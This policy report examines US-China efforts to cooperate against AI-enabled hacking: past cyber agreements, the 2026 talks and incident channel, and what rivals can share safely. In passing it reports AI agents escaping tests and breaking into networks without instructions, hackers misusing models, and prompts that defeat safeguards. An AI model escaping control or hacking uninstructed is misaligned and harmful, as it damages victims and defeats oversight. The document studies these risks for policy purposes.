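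The recipient should also be unable to turn the help against the giver, a condition that only some kinds of help against AI-enabled hacking meet. A notice that an AI agent has escaped from a test is fairly safe to send, like a launch notice, though it may embarrass the sender. Details of an unrepaired software flaw are far more dangerous to share, because the recipient's hackers could use them before anyone fixes it. Bucknall and colleagues warn that joint research on AI safety can improve a rival's models, expose secrets or let someone plant a backdoor. They think research on shared protocols and ways to verify agreements may be safer.

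Verifying compliance is the hardest part. Michael O'Hanlon, an American contributor to the Brookings collection, points out that computers lack the large, distinctive physical footprint that helps inspectors monitor traditional weapons. A navy can see whether a rival's destroyer is on patrol, but an intelligence agency cannot easily tell whether its rival has withheld a warning or an exploit. Safeguards are easier to check on models that a company sells or publishes, because outsiders can test them, as the British institute did with Kimi. Outsiders cannot test the models that a government keeps for itself.

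A broken promise to report uninstructed hacking would be hard to detect, since even the victim may not notice the intrusion. Governments would therefore have to keep such a promise mainly out of self-interest, as in the second set of numbers. A government would report an escaped agent if it feared that the victim might otherwise mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack.

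## What came of earlier cyber agreements between rivals?

The United States tried to settle parts of its hacking disputes with Russia and China long before AI models could break into a network. Its presidents reached understandings with Russia in 2013 and 2021 and with China in 2015, and by 2026 American and Chinese police were working together against online fraud. Each arrangement covered only a small part of the problem, and people still argue about how much any of them changed.

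### A hotline for cyber incidents

The June 2013 *Joint Statement by President Barack Obama and President Vladimir V. Putin* listed military, criminal and terrorist uses of "information and communications technologies" among the most serious security challenges of the century. That phrase avoided a choice between the American term "cybersecurity" and the broader Russian term "information security".

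The White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security* sets out the practical measures. If an American power company found malware that seemed to come from Russia, the American computer emergency team could send the technical details to its Russian counterpart. The State Department could also formally question Russia's defence ministry through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, a link that both countries had staffed around the clock since the Cold War. If the incident grew into a crisis, the White House cybersecurity coordinator could call the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council on a secure line. The two militaries had already exchanged unclassified papers on their cyber strategies.

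The package was meant to prevent a misunderstood incident from causing a crisis, and it contained no promise to stop hacking. It also created a working group to assess new threats. The group first met in Washington on November 21 and 22, 2013, according to the White House's *Joint Statement on the Inaugural Meeting of the U.S.-Russia Bilateral Presidential Commission*. Russia annexed Crimea four months later, and the United States suspended the commission the group belonged to.

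The communication links survived. American officials told reporters that the White House first used them for a cyber matter on October 31, 2016, eight days before the presidential election. Earlier that month Washington had publicly accused Russia of hacking and leaking emails to interfere in the vote. The White House sent a written warning through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, although the press called the new link a "red phone". Russia denied interfering.

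Some American officials were reassured when they saw no attack on the vote count on election day. That is weak evidence that the warning worked, because Russia may never have planned such an attack, and the leaks of stolen emails continued until the eve of the vote. But the package was never meant for a case like this one, in which Washington already believed that the Kremlin had ordered the hacking and there was no misunderstanding to clear up. An AI agent that broke into a foreign network by itself would be much closer to what the link's designers had in mind.

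In September 2020, Putin proposed that the two countries resume regular use of these channels and promise to stay out of each other's elections. A senior American prosecutor dismissed the offer as propaganda.

### The Obama-Xi pledge

The agreement with China went further, because it restricted hacking itself. When Xi visited Washington in September 2015, he and Obama promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage, or "knowingly support" anyone who did. Both governments could still spy for military and diplomatic purposes. That summer the United States had disclosed the theft of more than 20 million people's records from its federal personnel office. American officials suspected China, but the pledge would not have prohibited such a theft.

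The two governments also promised to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime investigations. Ministers were to meet twice a year to review the speed and quality of each side's responses, with a hotline for requests that were delayed. They held three meetings by the end of 2016. In their account of the first meeting, Chinese state media said the investigation had found that criminals had stolen the personnel records. Beijing had reportedly arrested some hackers shortly before Xi's visit, but outsiders could not tell whether they were the culprits. The Trump administration replaced these meetings with a new dialogue, which met in October 2017 and then lapsed.

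The best-known evidence on the pledge comes from FireEye, an American security company that by then owned Mandiant. Its *Redline Drawn* (2016) examines 262 intrusions since early 2013, 182 of them into American networks, by 72 groups that the company suspected of working from China or in its interests. FireEye recorded more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). In the nine months after the pledge, it saw 13 Chinese groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan, compared with the 60 to 70 groups it had tracked in 2013. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that China appeared to be keeping its word. FireEye sold protection against these hackers, so it had little commercial reason to understate their activity.

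But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge cannot have started it. FireEye did notice a further drop just before Xi's visit and thought Beijing might have arranged it to avoid embarrassment.

American pressure fits the timing better. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers, the first time it had charged a foreign government's staff with hacking for commercial gain. In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions against hackers who threatened the American economy, and by September the administration was reportedly preparing to use them against Chinese companies. A week before Xi arrived, Obama told business leaders that the measures would show this was "not just a matter of us being mildly upset". Because China made its pledge under threat of sanctions, it is hard to separate the effect of the pledge from that of the threat.

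Xi also had his own reasons to rein in the hackers. He was centralising control of the armed forces and punishing officials who used state resources for their own ends, presumably including military hackers who stole secrets for companies on the side. This could have reduced intrusions without any American action. But the biggest change came only at the end of 2015, when Xi created a new military force responsible for cyber operations. FireEye also gave some credit to publicity about Chinese hacking, but it was still counting more than 70 intrusions a month 14 months after Mandiant exposed Unit 61398 in February 2013.

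Another possibility is that the hackers became harder to detect. FireEye could count only what it detected, mostly among its own customers. After a report exposed one group's tools in late 2014, the group replaced many of them, partly with tools designed to evade detection. But another group kept using the same tools against chemical companies from mid-2014 to June 2016, and FireEye found no sign of a coordinated change. Some groups had moved on to targets in other countries. Kurt Baumgartner of the Russian security company Kaspersky told Reuters that one of them appeared to have stopped attacking American energy companies and turned to government and diplomatic targets in Russia and its neighbours.

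Later American charges make concealment look more important. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with working for the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, in a hacking campaign that began years before the pledge. They had allegedly broken into companies that run other companies' computer systems. One such intrusion can reach dozens of customers, so a count of intrusions may understate the theft. American officials called the campaign a violation of the 2015 commitment. China denied the charges. A month before they were announced, a senior official at the National Security Agency had said that China was well beyond the limits of the agreement.

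A breach of the pledge is hard to prove even with good evidence of an intrusion, because whether a theft breaks the pledge depends on its purpose. FireEye described a group that returned to an American software company in early 2016, after the pledge, to look at files on navigation projects. Either the Chinese air force or a Chinese manufacturer might want such files. The hackers took no data that time, and FireEye said that it often could not tell commercial from security espionage without knowing who used the data. It also could not say how closely the state directed each of the 72 groups, which ranged from military units to contractors and possibly criminals, so Beijing could deny "knowingly" supporting some of them.

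The pledge probably helped to keep commercial hacking down after American pressure and Xi's reforms had begun to reduce it. The pledge may have lasted two or three years. By the time the United States charged the two men, it was in a trade war with China, and little goodwill remained between the two countries.

### The REvil arrests

The main dispute with Russia was about criminals. In May 2021 a ransomware attack by a gang that American officials believed was in Russia led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major fuel supply to the American east coast. At a summit in Geneva on June 16, President Joe Biden gave Putin a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure that hackers should leave alone. The two presidents agreed that experts from both sides would discuss the subject, but they published no agreement on ransomware.

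About two weeks later REvil, another ransomware gang, used the servers of the software company Kaseya to attack businesses around the world. Biden called Putin, urged him to act against such gangs and said the United States would do whatever was necessary to defend itself. American officials then passed information about suspects to Russia through the new expert group. On January 14, 2022, the FSB announced that it had raided addresses across Russia and detained 14 suspected members of REvil at the United States' request. An American official said one of them was responsible for the Colonial Pipeline attack.

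It was the most Russia had ever visibly done against ransomware for the United States. Russia was massing troops around Ukraine at the time, and many observers suspected Putin wanted a bargaining chip. The full-scale invasion began less than six weeks later. In April, a Russian security official said Washington had withdrawn from the talks and closed the channel.

The Russian courts never dealt with REvil's ransomware. The Record's *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025) reports that only eight of the 14 went to trial. *Four members of REvil sentenced by Russian court* (Dissent, 2024), a translation of a Russian newspaper report, says that in October 2024 a military court in St Petersburg convicted four of them of trading in stolen payment data, and two of these also of using and distributing malicious software. All four went to prison. In June 2025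 another court sentenced the other four to five years each but released them immediately because of the time they had already spent in detention. It also confiscated two BMWs, a Mercedes and more than a million dollars in roubles and dollars. Prosecutors said these four had stolen card details, mainly from Americans.

Russian defence lawyers blamed the narrow charges on the United States, which had stopped cooperating and so had not supplied evidence of ransomware attacks on American companies. This is plausible, since most of the victims were abroad. But Russian prosecutors could presumably have examined the computers they had seized, and there is little sign that they tried hard to investigate the attacks. The United States had more success with Poland, an ally, which arrested a Ukrainian member of REvil in October 2021 and extradited him. In 2024 an American court sentenced him to more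 than 13 years in prison.

The episode showed that the FSB could find the suspects when the Kremlin wanted them, so Russia's earlier inaction looks more like a choice than a lack of police skill. The war has since given Moscow another reason to leave cybercriminals alone. According to The Record, Russia increasingly uses them for spying and hacking because it can deny responsibility for what they do.

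American and Russian police have nevertheless resumed contact. In August 2026 FBI Director Kash Patel described months of quiet work with Russia against violent criminal networks. That October the Russian newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, citing an American broadcaster, reported that Patel had arrived in Russia and was expected to meet the FSB. Neither government had published an agenda, so it is unclear whether ransomware was on it.

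### Raids on scam compounds

Cooperation between American and Chinese police has gone further. It focuses on scam compounds, buildings where hundreds of people, many of them trafficked and held against their will, work full time defrauding strangers online. In a typical scheme, known as "pig-butchering", a worker spends weeks winning a victim's affection and then recommends investing in cryptocurrency through a fake trading website, which sends the money to the gang. Cyber scams cost Americans $16 billion in 2025, according to The Record's *US, China partner on scam center takedown in Dubai* (2026). Chinese gangs control most of the compounds, and they defraud Chinese citizens too.

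In April 2026 the FBI, China's Ministry of Public Security and the Dubai police broke up at least nine scam centres. The FBI's investigation began with complaints from American victims and used information from Meta and financial records. Dubai police made 275 arrests and Thai police made one, according to the IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests* (2026). Three of those arrested in Dubai and the person arrested in Thailand faced fraud charges in San Diego.

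*Under Patel, FBI forges unprecedented law enforcement ties with China, Russia* (Winter, 2026) quotes a later FBI claim of 300 arrests, $300 million seized and thousands of workers freed. The first American announcement mentioned neither the money nor the freed workers. The Chinese ministry's account, reported in Xinhua's *China-U.S. law enforcement cooperation yields tangible results* (2026), also gives 276 arrests, so 276 is the safer figure.

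The two police forces now have working groups on online fraud, drugs, violent crimes against children and fugitives. Patel told Winter that Chinese officers visit the United States one month and FBI agents go to China the next, and that the two sides speak every day. They have also returned fugitives to each other, although their countries have no extradition treaty. Chen, Zhang and Woo (2026) report in *China’s top police chief and FBI director vow closer law enforcement cooperation* that in July 2026 China handed over an American suspected of murdering a spouse, days after the United States sent back a man accused of kidnapping and killing Chinese citizens abroad.

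American officials disagree about whether this is wise. Jeff Crocker, a retired FBI supervisor, told Winter that the visits were "great cover" for Chinese and Russian spies. Patel replied that the FBI vets its visitors and takes precautions against spying. Some American officials have accused China of using raids on scam centres to tighten its hold on Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, and several government experts told The Record that money from Chinese state-backed investment projects was mixed with the compounds' money. But the FBI's co-deputy director, Andrew Bailey, said the bureau had found clear links to Chinese criminals but no evidence that the Chinese government ran the compounds, according to China National News' *"Chinese criminal enterprises" linked to "scam compounds throughout Southeast Asia and beyond"*.

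The United States can do some of this work without China's help. In September 2026 it took action against Xinbi Guarantee, an online marketplace for scammers, and froze $52 million in cryptocurrency in one day, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force Conducts Seizures of Chinese-Run Illicit Scammer Marketplace* (2026). But Chinese criminals run Xinbi, and American agents cannot arrest anyone in China.

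The raids are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence of cooperation on hacking than the phrase "cyber fraud" suggests. A pig-butchering gang persuades people to send money and does not need to break into a computer. Its workers are of little use to an intelligence service, so China loses nothing when Dubai arrests them. A better test would be an American request for help with the students in Changsha who used AI agents to search for unknown software flaws. One of the students was applying for a job in offensive hacking at the time, and China might well prefer to employ such people.

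### Why the promises were kept, and for how long

All four arrangements were narrow, which is largely why governments could accept them. China could give up commercial theft without giving up espionage, and Russia could arrest 14 people without breaking up the rest of its ransomware trade. But the narrow terms also left each government free to continue whatever it valued most. The same would probably be true of an agreement on AI-enabled hacking. A promise to act against independent criminals would be easier to obtain than a promise to stop using proxies, but it would reduce the danger less.

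In most of these cases, refusing to cooperate also risked consequences. China risked sanctions in 2015, and Biden had told Putin that the United States would act alone if necessary. The recent police work with China grew out of a wider bargain, in which Washington halved a 20% tariff in November 2025 after Xi promised to act against the trade in ingredients for fentanyl, the drug behind most American overdose deaths. The 2013 package came without a comparable threat, but it also required very little of either side. Pressure can also backfire. When the Justice Department charged the five Chinese officers in 2014, Beijing suspended an existing working group on cyber issues, and it did not make the pledge Washington wanted until more than a year later.

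How long cooperation lasted depended mostly on the wider relationship between the states. The quarrels that interrupted it were usually about something else, such as Crimea, trade, Ukraine or Taiwan. China broke off police cooperation with the United States in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University saw little new in the recent revival of this cooperation when interviewed for *“前所未有”！涉及中国，FBI局长最新表态* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (环球时报). Wu said police cooperation had always shrunk when Washington put more pressure on China and had grown again when American officials found they could not do without it. Wu did see progress in its scope, which now includes online fraud and a limited number of joint operations, whereas the two sides used to exchange only information.

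The link through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers lasted longer, perhaps because it did not depend on continued goodwill. Its staff were on duty anyway, and the White House could still use it to send its warning in 2016, two and a half years after the working group had stopped meeting. Joint raids and visits need new approval each time, so either government can end them by refusing a visa.

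## What have the United States and China agreed on AI since 2024?

The United States and China have rarely held official talks on AI. Between May 2024 and November 2026, they held one meeting dedicated to AI, in Geneva, added AI to one round of trade talks, and discussed it at five meetings between their presidents. They have never published a joint text on the subject. Each government issues its own account afterwards, so the firmest commitments are those that appear in both accounts. If only one government reports a promise, the other can deny having made it. Remarks by unnamed officials do not commit either government.

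### Geneva, Lima and Busan

At a summit in California in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed that their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI. Their officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Unnamed American officials had told reporters beforehand that U.S. limits on technology exports were not negotiable.

Both governments called the Geneva meeting constructive, but their written accounts have little else in common. The White House said the American side had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. China's foreign ministry said its side had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for AI rules. The two governments did not hold a second round of talks before Biden left office.

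The United States and China made their first specific commitment on AI on November 16, 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima. Both governments wrote afterward that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The nuclear commitment covers the decision to launch but not the warning systems that inform it. A government could therefore use an AI system that wrongly reported an incoming missile without breaching it, as long as a person decided how to respond. The commitment also provides no means of inspection. Both governments could accept it easily because neither is known to have wanted a machine to decide whether to launch.

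In Trump's second term, he and Xi first discussed AI in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, 2025. According to China's account, Xi named AI as a promising field for cooperation, along with telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious disease. The White House's fact sheet covered topics such as soybeans, rare earths and fentanyl but contained no commitment on AI risks, and there is no written sign that Trump took up Xi's offer. Police cooperation on fraud moved faster, and the raids in Dubai followed within six months.

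### The protocol on terrorists

Criminals and terrorists became a topic of the official talks in 2026. Shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing that May, the two governments were considering formal AI talks that would cover misuse by non-state actors, according to OECD's *US-China Consider Formal AI Talks to Prevent Military and Economic Crises* (2026), a summary of press reports. Around the time of the visit, Bessent promised a protocol to keep the most advanced models from terrorists and other rogue actors. His promise is the closest any official on either side has come to committing to joint action against non-state hackers who use AI.

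The promise came from Bessent, however, and the summit ended without a joint statement. Shedd, a former American intelligence official quoted by Kharon, a company that sells research on security risks, thought its absence was revealing. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), presented a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and, by Kharon's description, emphasised aircraft orders, farm exports and new boards for trade and investment. Trump and Xi also agreed to start talks on AI between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), but this is a much smaller commitment than a protocol.

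The kind of protocol Bessent described would have been hard to write, because it would have required China to stop some of its companies from publishing model weights. China evidently did not stop them, since Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro six months after the summit.

For two months after the summit, there was little public sign of the AI talks. In July, five unnamed people with knowledge of the plans told Reuters that the talks would take place in September, with Bessent leading the American side, according to Quartz (2026). The two governments had not yet settled the dates, participants or agenda. The talks did take place in September, and Bessent led the American side.

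### The September talks

Bessent met Chinese officials led by He Lifeng, the vice premier in charge of China's trade negotiations, in Manhattan on September 20. He proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), an Associated Press report. The two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

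The Chinese account was vaguer. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, calls the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive", a stock phrase that could describe almost any meeting. On September 24, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats from the two countries had already met to discuss AI in Geneva two years earlier.

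AI was added to trade talks that were already in their eighth round and that both presidents cared about, so Bessent and He could take a proposal straight to the presidents. But a dispute over tariffs could now stop the AI talks as well. The trade truce was due to expire within months, and in September the presidents extended it by only two months. Treasury and commerce ministries also do not investigate intrusions, so someone else would have to judge whether an alert about a runaway agent was true.

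### Two accounts of the Washington summit

Xi's state visit to Washington ended on September 25. That day the summit seemed to have produced no formal agreement on AI, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit. But late that night the White House published a fact sheet with two commitments on AI, and Beijing published its own version on September 26.

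The American text is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese text is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). China's cabinet, the State Council, used the same wording on AI as the ministry. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the State Council's wording beside the American version.

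| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject of the dialogue | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |

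These are the only commitments on a dialogue and an incident channel that both governments have put in writing. The texts match closely enough that officials must have negotiated them together, and neither government can easily deny agreeing to a channel.

The American and Chinese accounts differ most obviously in what they call the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and that, according to the White House, both sides agreed to use "super intelligence" instead. The English version of the Chinese text does not use the new term. In practice the two names probably refer to the same models. But researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, and by that definition an intrusion by one of today's agents would not be an "SI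 incident". A government could use this ambiguity to avoid reporting an embarrassing accident.

AI is the seventh of eight items on the Chinese list. The sixth praises the two countries' police for solving drug cases together and catching dozens of suspects, but it does not mention hackers or the online fraud that the same forces had been working on. According to the Chinese text, the two militaries will also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. It is unclear whether officials would use the military line or the AI channel if an AI agent broke into a military network.

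The Associated Press, in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), judged that the summit had brought no major breakthroughs and that the Chinese statement was "light on details". Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, was more hopeful and saw the working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms as an attempt to make stable relations last, after they had depended so much on the two leaders getting along.

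The emergency AI notification channel was still only an idea in early October. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reported on October 3 that Washington was going to propose such a system, a week after both governments announced that they had agreed to create one. Both can be true if the presidents had agreed that there should be a channel and left its terms for later.

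### What Bessent expected

Bessent gave the fullest description of the plans on November 10, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. The Treasury released the prepared text the same evening, by which time it was November 11 in Asia. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises the passage on AI. The dialogue was meant to guard against risks the two countries shared and to prevent misunderstanding between them. Bessent expected it to produce three things:

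- an exchange of best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release;
- work on keeping human judgement in command of the technology;
- a direct channel through which either country could promptly alert the other to serious incidents "involving its models".

*Newsroom America* paraphrases the speech, so the exact terms may differ, but the last phrase puts the duty to warn on the country whose model is involved. That suits an accident like the one at Hugging Face, where the laboratory had the logs and the victim did not know whose agents they were. It suits crime less well, because Beijing may know nothing about it when an extortionist in a third country runs a Chinese open-weight model on a private computer. The victim's government would know more, but this wording would give it no particular duty to share what it knows.

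Bessent's description also no longer mentioned terrorists and rogue actors. The "shared risks" may still include them, but testing, human judgement and accidents all concern how companies and governments run their own models, whereas the protocol in May was about keeping other people from using those models.

Beijing also did not adopt Bessent's list. China's September text does not mention testing before release. Xinhua's report on the speech, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), mentions the dialogue and its two general aims but neither the testing nor the channel. The two sides also differed on whether the dialogue had begun. Bessent described it as under way, while Shi and Liu wrote that the two countries were "currently establishing" it. The details of the channel therefore came only from the U.S. side,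 but Xinhua's omissions do not prove that China had become less enthusiastic about the idea, since state media leave things out for many reasons.

### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on November 19, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump told reporters that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" on AI but did not explain what these would be. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke notes in a December column, *The AI arms race has a new front*. These statements are compatible but too general to change what a laboratory or a ministry does.

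A day later, Bessent made a more specific claim, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. He counted this among the main achievements of the trip. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

The agreement's scope is also unclear, because Bessent described it in several ways in the same interview. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him applying it to "any military decisions that SI makes", then to "major military actions", and finally to launching a "major military operation". If an officer approved a hacking campaign against a foreign port and left AI agents to choose which computers to attack, the campaign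 would satisfy the last version, since a person launched it, but break the first. Officials could also argue that hacking for intelligence is not a military action, in which case none of the versions would apply.

The Lima understanding was more solid than the Shenzhen one because it dealt with a single decision and both governments recorded it in nearly identical words. If Bessent's account is right, the Shenzhen understanding is much broader, but it would be easier for Beijing to interpret narrowly or for a later American administration to forget.

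In the same interview, Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. In May, he had presented the misuse of powerful models as a problem for the two countries to solve together. By November, at least when speaking to an American audience about Chinese models, he was presenting it as a reason to stay ahead of China. The two positions are compatible, since a country can compete and still share a warning. But Chinese officials who already suspected Washington of using safety to hold them back would have found some support for that view in the interview.

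### Did the November dialogue take place?

It is not clear whether the AI talks due in November took place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had still not announced a separate date with less than two weeks of the month left. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the talks took place, that they were postponed, or that the channel was working.

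One innocent explanation is that the two governments may have intended the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen to count as the planned exchange, which The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) calls a "Shenzhen dialogue". Neither September text specifies who must attend an "exchange", and the presidents did talk about AI. But if the aim is to compare methods of testing models, a conversation between presidents is a poor substitute for a meeting of specialists. Officials could also have met without announcing it.

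Governments can also have a channel without announcing it. The public learned of the White House's 2016 cyber warning to Moscow only because officials later told reporters. The lack of an announcement is therefore weak evidence that the AI channel does not exist. It is still a problem, because a laboratory that discovers an escaped agent cannot ask its government to use a channel the laboratory does not know about.

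### Which incidents count?

Neither government has defined an "incident". The Associated Press described the American proposal as covering threats to national security, and Bessent later spoke of "serious" incidents, but neither limit is in the September texts. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria and a common idea of how to respond, one side could still mistake a technical accident for an attack.

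The 2026 cases show how much depends on the definition. In the Hugging Face break-in, American agents attacked an American company, so Washington could reasonably have told China nothing. But Hugging Face has users around the world, and at first nobody knew whose agents had been inside its servers. The agent that entered the Australian government's portal did little harm and did not affect China. If it had entered a Chinese health ministry's portal, Beijing would surely have called the incident serious, while Washington might have called it a minor accident during a test.

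The students in Changsha, who used Claude against Chinese companies, are a harder case because it is unclear whether an "incident involving its models" includes misuse by customers. If it does, the United States would have to warn China about hackers in China who might be working for the Chinese government, and American officials would probably hesitate to do that. If it doesn't, the channel leaves out nearly everything that criminals do with AI.

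### Who answers, and how fast?

According to EconoTimes, public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. The Treasury negotiated for the United States, but nobody has announced that it will staff the channel. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers had permanent staff and a known counterpart in Moscow, but it isn't known whether the AI channel will have either.

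The only standard of speed is "promptly," which comes from Bessent's speech rather than the shared texts and could mean an hour or a week. In cases like the Hugging Face and Australian break-ins, a promise between Washington and Beijing to be prompt would also have no effect until the laboratory had found the problem and reported it to its own government.

### Is non-state hacking still on the agenda?

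The written commitments from September do not mention criminals, terrorists or hacking, though a dialogue on "risks and benefits" could cover extortion carried out with AI agents. Nobody has published a text of the protocol that Bessent promised in May. He may have folded it into the dialogue, the Chinese may have declined it, or it may never have been more than a remark at a press appearance.

Incidents are the subject that appears in both texts, and the term fits hacking that an AI does without instructions better than it fits crime. This is roughly what one would expect if governments agree most easily when the culprit is useful to neither of them. It also meant that the two governments did not have to discuss who counts as a terrorist, or whether China should stop its companies from publishing models.

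Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could settle some of these points there, but they will also have to decide what to do about tariffs and the trade truce.

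## What could rivals tell each other without helping each other attack?

Washington and Beijing have agreed to create an AI incident channel but have not published any rules on what a warning should contain. The content matters because information that helps one government protect a hospital may also help the other's spies break into one. Proposals for cooperation range from sending a short notice that an AI agent has escaped to sharing the details of unpatched software flaws.

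### Four ways cooperation can backfire

Bucknall and colleagues identify four ways joint research on AI safety could harm a participating country, which provide a useful framework for comparing such proposals. The research could make AI more capable everywhere, including at dangerous tasks. It could help a rival catch up. It could expose secrets unrelated to AI, since two governments that jointly studied AI attacks on power grids would have to describe their own grids. It could also give a rival a chance to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

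Bucknall and colleagues expect less trouble when rivals work together on shared protocols and verification than on shared infrastructure or evaluating models. Shared protocols mostly record what both sides already know. Research on verification, meaning ways to check a claim about an AI system, is also fairly safe, because an inspector may need to learn only whether the claim is true. They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries photographed one another's territory from the air using certified sensors of an agreed resolution, so each country knew beforehand how much detail the others would see.

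The framework is about research, but the same risks arise when governments send each other messages. The table compares five kinds of information, ordered roughly from least to most revealing.

| Information | How it could help a rival attack | What else it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent incident warning | Very little, unless it describes an unrepaired flaw | How the sender monitors its networks |
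| Report on misuse | Successful prompts could defeat a model's safeguards | How a company detects hackers, and who they are |
| Common limits on models | Very little | Which abilities each government fears most |
| Testing methods | Some methods also make a model better at hacking | Weaknesses in the sender's own systems |
| Details of vulnerabilities | Directly, until users install a repair | Which software the sender's experts examine |

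The order can change with the level of detail. An outline of a testing procedure may reveal less than a report on one hacker that includes every prompt the hacker typed.

Talks can also reveal things neither side meant to share. Former American officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) see this as a benefit, because Washington would learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably expect the Americans to try to learn these things, and hope to learn something too.

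### Urgent warnings

Kyle Chan's essay in the Brookings collection calls for formal and informal emergency lines between the two governments. Chan's example is "spoofing", in which a gang attacks one country and makes the attack appear to come from the other. Xiao would begin with designated emergency contacts at the relevant agencies and develop them into a fuller crisis system later. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, is wary of agreements with China but accepts crisis channels because they would not constrain American AI development.

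The United States and China already have hotlines, but Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, consider them too slow and too short of technical expertise. The line between the two defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice for a call. Calls on the line between the capitals went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, by a former American diplomat, cites the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in 2023 as another case in which the two countries had a line and did not use it.

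Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, want civilians to run the new channel because military contacts are especially vulnerable to political quarrels. They suggest the State Department, with help from the testing centre CAISI, for the American side, and the foreign ministry and internet regulator for the Chinese side. Participation would be voluntary. Staff would exchange technical facts but not intelligence or accusations, and would send routine messages between emergencies to keep the channel working.

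Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose adding regular meetings modelled on the two militaries' talks about encounters at sea. Officials would agree on definitions and procedures in advance and review incidents together afterwards. Kelly and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology also want the two governments to talk regularly before a crisis. According to the institute's *Ahead of Beijing*, it has developed a method for spotting early signs that people are losing control of an AI system, and has presented it in Shanghai and Beijing. Laboratories could use an agreed list of such signs to decide when to raise the alarm, and the list need not reveal anything about a particular accident.

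Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, wants the American and Chinese governments to define "red lines" on AI-enabled hacking, model theft and the use of models by non-state actors, as part of a crisis mechanism. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) say they think the talks can't achieve that much for now. They prefer regular exchanges between specialists, perhaps with a promise to contact each other about urgent developments. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, treats an "AI red phone" as only a first step towards discussing how to slow AI development. It also recommends that American officials brief their Chinese counterparts on the Hugging Face break-in and take questions.

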